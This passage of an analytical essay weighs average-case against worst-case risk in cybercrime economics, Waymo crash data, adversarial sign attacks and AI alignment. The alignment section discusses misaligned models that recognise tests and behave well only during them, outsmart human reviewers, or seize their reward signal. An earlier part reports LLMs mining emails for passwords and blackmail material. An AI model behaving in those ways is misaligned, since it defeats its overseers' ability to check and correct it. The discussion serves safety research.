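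P(viable | signs) ≈ *d* × P(signs | viable) / P(signs | not viable)

The attack pays only if this probability is at least *T*, so the signs must be at least *T*/*d* times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must pay, the factor is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500.

In a country of 10 million people, that means 1,000 viable targets. An attacker who picks people at random succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but needs one success in every 20 to break even. If the attacker finds a sign that half of the viable targets have, but only one in 1,000 other people have, then attacking everyone with the sign means attacking 500 viable people and about 10,000 others. Roughly one attack in 21 succeeds, which is about what the attacker needs. The rate falls slightly short because the formula drops a small term, and the exact factor is 526. The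 other 500 viable people are not attacked because they don't have the sign.

Such informative signs are rare. Herley compares the attacker's problem with medical screening, where doctors have decades of data and millions of known cases. By his figures, a mammogram is positive for 94% of women with breast cancer and 6.5% of women without it, a ratio of about 14.5. With a sign as informative as a mammogram, the attacker in the example would succeed about once in 690 attempts and go broke.

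An attacker can require stronger signs that a person is viable, but fewer viable people will show them. In another of Herley's examples, 1 person in 100,000 is viable and 1 attack in 10 must pay off. With a plausible selection method, the attacker can then profitably target less than 1% of viable people. Learning which signs matter is also difficult, because the attacker needs many past victims to find out what they have in common.

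Herley therefore advises everyone to defend against scalable attacks, but says most people can neglect attacks whose viable targets are rare and hard to recognise, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Defenders can also make it harder for attackers to pick out viable targets. A bank could create phantom accounts that look promising but contain nothing, so that criminals waste effort on them. This works well against an attacker who has to make a profit, though it would make no sense against a Mallory who tries everything.

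### From access to money

A stolen bank password is hard to turn into cash. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules" who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits this kind of theft, which would explain why stolen credentials reportedly sold for less than a penny per dollar in the account. Criminals could buy access to infected computers for $100 to $180 per thousand, or less than 20 cents each. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

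This part of the argument has held up least well. Herley mentioned ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, in a single sentence, as a possible strategy that works best on people without backups. It later became one of the most popular ways to make money from a break-in. The victim pays the attacker directly, and the files need to be valuable only to their owner. Attacks still had to be profitable, but the new business model made many more people worth attacking.

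The condition also applies only to attackers who want money. Spies, vandals, vengeful former partners and the state agencies that encryption standards have to withstand may accept a financial loss. And the condition limits how often attacks happen, but not how much harm each one does. Hackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan and wiped several of his devices. They earned nothing from it, but he lost a great deal. Honan thought himself lucky that they hadn't used his email to reach his bank, though Herley thinks they would probably have failed.

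### Two million attack signatures

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a related idea on records of real attacks. Earlier research had found that attackers on the web were using only about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that attackers use every opening. They argue that writing an exploit, a program that makes use of a vulnerability, takes a lot of work up front, while reusing one takes almost none. A "work-averse" attacker therefore keeps using an old exploit until it is no longer profitable.

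Suppose a vulnerability affects a share *θ* of *N* computers and owners install the repair at a rate *λ*. After time *t*, the number still open to attack is

*N*(*t*) = *Nθ*e<sup>−*λt*</sup>

Writing an exploit for a second flaw in the same version of a program is usually a waste of effort, because it gives the attacker access to the same computers as the first. An exploit for a different version reaches new computers. Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that mass attackers would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and go a long time between new exploits.

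They used data that the security company Symantec collected from more than a million computers over up to three years, and looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. In every class of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the pairs involved the same exploit. For browser plug-ins, attacks on a second flaw in the same version were the rarest, as predicted. For servers, the differences were too small to tell.

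Internet Explorer seemed to break the rule that attackers rarely use a second flaw in the same version of a program. A single pair of flaws in version 7 accounted for this. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other, rearranged and with the variables renamed, so the second exploit took almost no work to write, and attackers used it.

The study's data are from 2013 or earlier, cover only Symantec's customers, and record attempted attacks rather than profits. Its statistical model accounts for little more than a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues concede that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern as an unwillingness to work, although the many sellers in underground markets are evidence against a shortage. Under either explanation, the labour of writing exploits is what limits attackers.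 If that labour falls to zero in their model, the attacker can add a new exploit at any time, so the all-powerful attacker of the textbooks is a special case of the model.

### Advice that only accumulates

If most attacks never come, much security advice may be protecting people from attacks that would never happen. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that nobody could find this out by observation. For example, to refute the claim that an account is insecure unless its password has at least eight characters, someone would have to produce a shorter password that is secure. But "secure" means that nothing bad will happen in the future, and nobody can observe that. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but a defender of the rule can always answer that he has only been lucky so far.

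The opposite claim, that a measure is enough to keep an account safe, is easy to test because one break-in disproves it. Evidence can therefore show that people need more protection but never that they need less, so the list of recommendations grows. Proofs in cryptography have the same imbalance. A successful attack shows that a proof underestimated what attackers can do, but nothing can show that a proof overestimated it.

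Experts tell people to choose long, complicated passwords, use a different one for every account, never write them down and change them often. Herley found no organisation that supported this advice with evidence of better outcomes or a testable claim. Using a different password for each of 100 accounts, at a moderate strength of 40 random bits each, would alone require memorising 4,525 bits, including which password belongs to which account. That is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each rule is sufficient to stop some attack, but treating every rule as necessary produces an impossible list. People also have no way to rank the rules, and 231 security experts disagreed widely in a survey about which ones mattered most.

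One reply is the weaker claim that a measure improves security without being necessary. It should be possible to test this by comparing people who use the measure with people who don't. Herley considers three reasons why finding no difference would not settle the question. The measure may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may be ignoring the weakness it addresses only because an easier one is available. Or the harm may be too rare to measure. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, and a study has 10 million people in each group, there might be ten victims without the measure and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

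These are good reasons for caution, and Herley accepts them, but he argues that anyone who recommends a measure should say under what conditions it would make a visible difference. The lifeboat claim meets this test because it predicts that when ships sink, more people survive on those with lifeboats. He is more tolerant of measures that take effort only once, such as building a better encryption method into software, than of rules that take up users' time every day.

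In practice, security rules are sometimes dropped because there is evidence that they do harm, even though nobody has shown that they are unnecessary. In 2017, for example, NIST advised organisations to stop making people change their passwords at fixed intervals, partly because people respond with predictable changes such as raising the last digit by one.

A more serious difficulty is that any record of harm comes from a particular equilibrium. If someone uses a six-letter password for fifteen years without being hacked, that is evidence about what attacks cost during those years. If the cost falls, a precaution that was a waste of time can become worthwhile even if nothing about the user changes.

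### When tailored attacks become cheap

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025) that large language models would cause such a fall. Attackers had always had to choose between sending the same crude attack to millions of people and putting skilled people to work on one rich target. A model that can read a stranger's files and decide what to do with them lets attackers tailor attacks to millions of people. Errors matter little, because if a tenth of the attempts fail when the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the income.

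In one test, a language model searched half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional scanning tool found about 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, and the tool cost $1.50. A more capable model inferred from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use, but running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

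In another test, Carlini and colleagues had a model look for flaws in software that human attackers ignore because hardly anyone uses it. They gave the model the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 possible vulnerabilities, of which 19 were real and three were serious, at a total cost of $270. They had to check the reports by hand because the model could not yet do so, and they called the attack prohibitively expensive at that price. They based their case on models getting better and cheaper. On the password search, a small model from 2024 had done better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price.

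In Herley's example, suppose a successful attack brings in $2,000 and an attempt costs $100 of a criminal's time. To break even, the criminal must succeed in 1 attempt in 20. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, the criminal needs only 1 success in 2,000 attempts. If 1 person in 10,000 is still viable, the required factor falls from 500 to (1/2,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 5.

| | Attempt costs $100 | Attempt costs $1 |
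|---|---|---|
| Successes needed | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Signs must be more common among viable targets by a factor of | 500 | 5 |
| People attacked to reach 500 viable targets (of 10 million) | about 10,500 | about 1 million |

A sign as informative as a mammogram would now be more than sufficient. The attacker can use a sign found in half of the viable targets and a tenth of everyone else, and so attacks a million people instead of 10,000. Nearly all of them are poor targets whom no human criminal would have bothered to attack.

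The share of viable people would probably rise too, because a model could find something worth paying for in many more people's files and a cheaper attempt needs a smaller gain to cover its cost. If 1 person in 2,000 became viable, the factor at $1 an attempt would be one, so the attacker would need no signs and could attack people at random, as spammers do. Herley's advice to neglect non-scalable attacks would no longer apply, because the attacks would be cheap enough to aim at everyone.

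The calculation changes only the cost of an attempt. Money mules don't become cheaper when a model writes the email, and if every criminal can run the same attack, they compete for the same victims. Defenders can use the models too. Early evidence of a change was also weak. net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, a report from a conference on the economics of security, describes a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas which found that AI coding tools had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business.

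### The autumn of 2026

As late as September 2026, the expected wave of attacks had not come. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks in the coming months. He said that AI had made it possible to find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, though it had not created new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, so finding flaws had clearly become easier for defenders too.

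Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software built for testing an organisation's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and no tools that had previously been out of a typical attacker's reach. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough, so attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

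The economic account predicts this. The weaknesses were always there, and the cost of looking for them protected their owners. The account also explains why the agency could say that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen and still be worried. Ordinary precautions work as well as they ever did, but many organisations had been getting away without them. A break-in could refute the agency's claim that good practice is sufficient, though "good practice" is vague enough for someone to argue after any break-in that the victim hadn't followed it.

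Figures from Japan suggest how quickly the change may have come. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent personal data leaks, gives the number of reports of unauthorised access that the regulator received each month.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
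| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. The whole previous fiscal year had 1,256 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Small breaches increased along with large ones. Of the October cases where the number of people affected was known, about 93% involved 100,000 people or fewer, almost the same share as in April. The pattern would probably have been different if attackers had only become better at breaking into a few rich targets.

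The table counts reports rather than break-ins. A company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same incident, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients can produce dozens of reports. That may be part of the explanation, since a Nippon.com headline in December read *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The count also leaves out banks and telecommunications companies, so it misses any break-ins there. The regulator's figures are strong evidence of a sudden change but weaker evidence of its cause, because they don't record how the attackers worked. The same website's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, which the figures can't confirm.

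On 1 December the NCSC went further, telling organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install repairs within hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had already solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaw. Following the NCSC's advice is expensive because the work never ends. One study that Allodi and colleagues cite found that owners could take more than six months to repair 90% of vulnerable machines. Most owners could be slow without much risk while attackers took even longer to write new attacks.

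## Driverless cars judged by their crash rates

Driverless taxis are the clearest case for judging an AI system by its average outcome, because crash records stay useful longer than records of cyberattacks. Hardly anyone on the road is trying to cause a crash, whereas attackers change what they do, so a record of past attacks can go out of date within weeks.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

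| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The counts include every crash, whoever was at fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where its rate is only 48% lower than that of human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crash reports and found that human drivers repeatedly hit Waymo's cars.

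### Building the human benchmark

The human crash rate takes more work to calculate than Waymo's. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. For the human rate, Waymo uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then raises the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%.

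Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo also weights each area by the miles its own cars drive there. This gives San Francisco a benchmark more than three times as high as Phoenix's. The data don't allow a similar adjustment for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, the result is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo car that travels 100 miles and then hits another car has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

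### Checks and disputes

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own comparison. American insurers fund the institute (IIHS). Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 22% of 736 crashes as reportable. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily. Nobody can calculate its competitors' crash rates because they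 don't publish their mileage.

Several researchers interviewed for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) were unconvinced. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased analysis and that outsiders lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash reports, and that outside reviewers have occasionally found errors in them. Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark partly addresses this objection, but it also means the 82% applies only to city streets.

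Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. That is a fair criticism of the injury figures, but it can't explain the drop in pedestrian injuries or airbag openings, neither of which depends on whether anyone is in the Waymo.

The campaign group Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo has more serious crashes per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller rejects the claim in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo's figures make the claim hard to believe, though the company says no public data are good enough for a proper comparison with taxis. Waymo instead compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. That benchmark is appropriate for measuring how the cars affect a city's crash total, but a careful, sober driver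 deciding whether to ride in one would want a stricter one.

### Why the average works

Road hazards such as rain or a driver who brakes late aren't designed to exploit a car's weaknesses. Each crash usually hurts only a few people, so one crash can't outweigh all the others, as a single event can when losses have a fat tail. Injuries are also common enough to measure well. With about 180 injury crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 15% either way, far too small to explain the difference from human drivers.

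In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier set out two opposing arguments that both appeal to medical trials. A neurosurgeon wrote that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Someone who co-wrote a book on driverless cars argued that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. Schneier found both arguments compelling, but a reader correctly pointed out that researchers stop a trial for harm when more people die with the treatment than without it. Schneier's complaint about worst-case thinking applies to anyone who counts the deaths with driverless cars and ignores the deaths without them.

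Even with a lower crash rate per mile, a city could have more crashes if people travel more. Koopman would therefore judge the cars by deaths per person instead of deaths per mile. At Waymo's injury rate, people would have to travel more than five robotaxi miles for every mile they now drive themselves before injury crashes increased, which seems unlikely. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, almost every robotaxi mile adds risk.

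### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated how much longer. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, *n* has to be large enough that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

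*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the formula applies only if nobody has died. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles, although Zipper notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Allowing for two deaths raises the required distance to about 578 million miles.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two deaths and concluded that its record was worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. The division is correct, but two deaths are very weak evidence that Waymo is worse than average, because drivers with exactly the average rate would have two or more deaths over that distance about 47% of the time.

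Proving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars were 20% less deadly, they would need to drive more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence. If they halved the death rate, a little under two billion miles would be enough, which is consistent with Koopman's estimate of two billion. Detecting a 20% improvement in injuries takes 161 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than that, with a much larger improvement.

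Waymo agrees that its cars have driven too few miles to judge deaths alone, and groups deaths with serious injuries. The cars have had about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. This is good evidence that they prevent severe harm, and it would be surprising if deaths didn't fall too. But deaths might not fall as far, since fewer robotaxi passengers may wear seat belts, as Liu suspects, which would make a given crash deadlier.

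### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety," as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Its California freeway service had already been halted once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

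Waymo then issued two recalls, one over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and one because they didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that both appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

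None of these incidents would change the 82%, which covers city streets and counts only crashes. The department was considering what could have happened to people working in the closed lanes. An analyst using expected value could have made the same decision, because there was no good freeway average to weigh against the danger and the problem kept recurring. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars earlier in the year after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The ban also has a drawback, since some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead, and nobody knows yet which driver is safer there.

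### One driver in 4,488 cars

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a flaw in it is present in all of them, whereas one human driver's misreading of a roadwork sign doesn't make other drivers misread it. Copies of one AI agent can similarly share a fault. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. Shared software also lets engineers repair the whole fleet with one update, which is impossible with human drivers.

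An update can also introduce new faults. Koopman (2025) warned in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that every software update may invalidate the experience gained before it, and he has suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo pools data from different software versions because smaller samples would be less informative, and it tests each release before using it.

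Some faults would show up quickly. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 3 million miles a week last winter. At that pace, its average rate means about two injury crashes a week. A software version as dangerous as the average human driver would have about eleven, and the company would probably notice within a week. A version that doubled Waymo's usual rate would have about four, and the company might need a month to rule out bad luck.

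The average crash rate also doesn't show who bears the risk. If a car rarely hits anyone but repeatedly drives through roadworks, it may lower the total number of injuries while putting construction workers in more danger. Koopman expects the public to insist on judging robotaxis incident by incident for years, even if that isn't the best way to minimise total harm.

### Altered road signs

Security researchers have also studied people who might try to make the cars fail. In 2013, researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make image-recognition software misidentify it. A common defence is to train the software to minimise

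E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change, *ε* is the largest change allowed and *L* measures the software's error. The formula takes the error from the worst change to each picture, then averages it over pictures. Smoothed analysis averages first and then takes the worst case.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their test software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

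In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the threat model behind much of this research. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, and doesn't need a subtle alteration. Wind is more likely than an attacker to knock a sign over, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody ever attacks one. They complained that researchers were defending against attackers limited to tiny changes without identifying any real attacker who faced that limit. Tiny changes are still a useful test, because software that fails against them will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, but passing doesn't make a car secure.

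Later experiments on commercial systems gave mixed results. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 and began to speed up. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but most succeeded much less often than the original papers suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker has to keep the sign hidden during the car's whole approach.

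In 2023, protesters in San Francisco who wanted to stop robotaxis used a cruder method, immobilising the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in 2026 apparently did so without any attacker being involved. Both cases fit Gilmer and colleagues' argument.

An attacker who broke into the system that sends software to the cars would be a more serious threat, because a malicious update could reach the whole fleet, while a sticker affects only the traffic at one corner. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock mentioned cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes. Waymo's 271 million miles can't be used to estimate that risk, because an attacker could delay the first attack until the fleet was larger.

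## The case for treating AI alignment as a security problem

AI alignment is the problem of building an AI system with the goals its makers intended. If the makers fail and the system is capable enough, the system itself could search for ways around their precautions. Its good behaviour until then would be much weaker evidence of safety than Waymo's crash record.

Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared AI safety to computer security in a 2013 essay. He complained that people who proposed ways to make AI safe usually asked how a proposal would work and seldom how it would fail. One proposal was to limit an AI to written answers and have it give whichever answer it predicted would achieve the user's goal. A critic, Viliam Bur, imagined a patient asking such a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that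 the patient is certain to die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. This happens without malice on anyone's part, because the fatal answer scores higher than any treatment on the measure the designers chose. Muehlhauser added that endless scepticism makes no sense either, and that researchers still have to think in probabilities.

### Ordinary paranoia and fewer assumptions

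*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) develops the comparison through a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Coral's main example is a file that holds every user's password. A programmer with what Coral calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so the programmer encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The thief might find the key, so the programmer encrypts that too and hides another key, and could continue until there are seven. But a single bug that lets someone read the whole disk exposes all seven keys, and each new hiding place needs more code that might contain such a bug.

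Coral would rather not store the passwords at all. The computer can instead store a hash of each one, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. Security then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. A careful designer still protects the file, in case the hash function has a flaw.

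Coral also suggests writing down what a safety argument assumes, in terms that someone could check. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then see which assumptions to question. For example, "every password has at least 50 bits of randomness, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses" is easier to check than "nobody can guess the password", which only restates the desired conclusion. The limit on guesses holds if the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. Those conditions allow about 780 billion guesses at roughly 1.1 quadrillion possible passwords, so the attacker's chance of success is below one in a thousand.

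The entry on the *security mindset* on the discussion site LessWrong recommends arguments with as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain. An argument with ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, has about a 60% chance of being sound. With two assumptions at 99% each, the chance is about 98%. Cryptographers follow this pattern when they use reductions to rest the security of a whole scheme on the hardness of one problem.

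Yudkowsky applied the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of mental work. He was discussing how to measure an AI system's improvement so that it wouldn't improve rapidly overnight while nobody was watching, which the other person thought unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on anyone's guess about speed. He said the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. It should also use only the abilities that an operator has approved, because an operator with a stop button may react too slowly. These rules work whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond, provided that the system follows them, and much of the alignment problem is getting a system to follow such rules when it is capable of evading them.

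### One action in a million

Most programs misbehave on very few of their possible inputs, and Coral explains why this doesn't make them secure. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might construct one.

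The same thing happens with smaller numbers. If one in every million actions open to an AI system is disastrous, an action chosen at random is disastrous once in a million times. But a system that considers *n* random actions has at least one disastrous option among them with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>*n*</sup>

which is about 63% when *n* is a million. Reviewers who catch 99% of disastrous actions make a random choice a hundred times safer. Against a search, they only force the system to consider a hundred times as many actions.

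| Actions considered | Chance that at least one is disastrous | Chance that at least one is disastrous and the reviewers would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

A system can consider a disastrous action without taking it, as a chess program does with millions of losing moves. If one in a million possible actions is disastrous, and disaster is unrelated to how the system scores its options, the top-scoring action has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, however many the system considers. The danger arises when some disastrous action scores higher than all the harmless ones. The argument therefore depends on both a powerful search and a goal that disaster would serve. This is why Yudkowsky puts less weight on the word "adversary" than on optimisation, the process of selecting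 for particular outcomes.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, gives an example in which a disastrous action would serve an AI's goal. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This wouldn't be a malfunction, because the agent is designed only to maximise reward.

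### Probes and reactors

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's would cause human extinction. *Resources for Chapter 10*, the online supplement to the chapter "A Cursed Problem", describes alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe.

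Computer security is one of the book's three engineering comparisons, according to the summary in *IABIED Book Review*. Another is the space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but usually can't repair after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers will likewise be able to test their theories on AI systems too weak to be dangerous, but won't get a second try if the theories fail on the first system strong enough to defeat its makers. Having only one try is a reason for extreme caution even without an opponent. Waymo, by contrast, could learn from about 180 injury crashes because it could still improve its cars after each one.

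Yudkowsky and Soares's third comparison is to a nuclear reactor, where events can happen faster than human operators can respond and a small error can amplify itself. A chain reaction that grows by 1% each generation becomes about 21,000 times larger in a thousand generations, while one that shrinks by 1% each generation nearly dies out. They suggest that the margin between a useful AI worker and one that sets off runaway self-improvement could be just as narrow. The comparison shows how much a small difference would matter if the margin were that narrow, but it is not evidence that it is.

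### When to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that his colleagues assumed the worst for several different reasons and often confused these reasons with one another. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), he separates them because each calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

Yudkowsky's reason applies when something is optimising against you. Shlegeris expects that if ten clever people checked a capable, misaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI would find a trap they missed. The AI is selecting for strange actions that work, so a critic can't dismiss the trap just because it is strange. The critic has to show that the AI isn't selecting for such actions, or that the bad actions are too hard to find.

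Things may also go badly because most of the possible outcomes are bad, even though nothing is selecting for harm. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until it scores well. Some researchers think that most of the networks training could produce would have the wrong goals. Shlegeris answers a sceptic of this view by arguing about the proportions. If half of the possible networks were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of a good outcome.

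Shlegeris wrote the essay because he had just noticed himself confusing these two situations. A misaligned AI may try to get past its developers' tests, but the training process that produces it isn't trying to harm anyone. Suppose 10% of the models a training process produces are misaligned, and tests catch 90% of those while passing every aligned model. A developer who retrains until a model passes ends up with a misaligned one only 1.1% of the time. If misaligned models can recognise the tests and behave well during them, the tests catch none and the figure stays at 10%. Blocking some of the ways they evade the tests helps little as long as other ways still work.

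The risk from dangerous models depends on how often training produces them, so the mere possibility of such a model matters little if training almost never produces one. But training is a search that favours models that score well. If misaligned models can exploit a flaw in the scoring, training can produce them far more often than a random draw from the possible models would.

Shlegeris's other reasons are about where to direct effort, and don't require believing that things will go badly. One, which cryptographers also use, is that a method built for the worst conditions also works in easier ones. Some alignment researchers therefore design methods that don't require looking inside a model, even though they expect to have tools for doing so. This approach is sensible until the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible or make the solution take too many resources.

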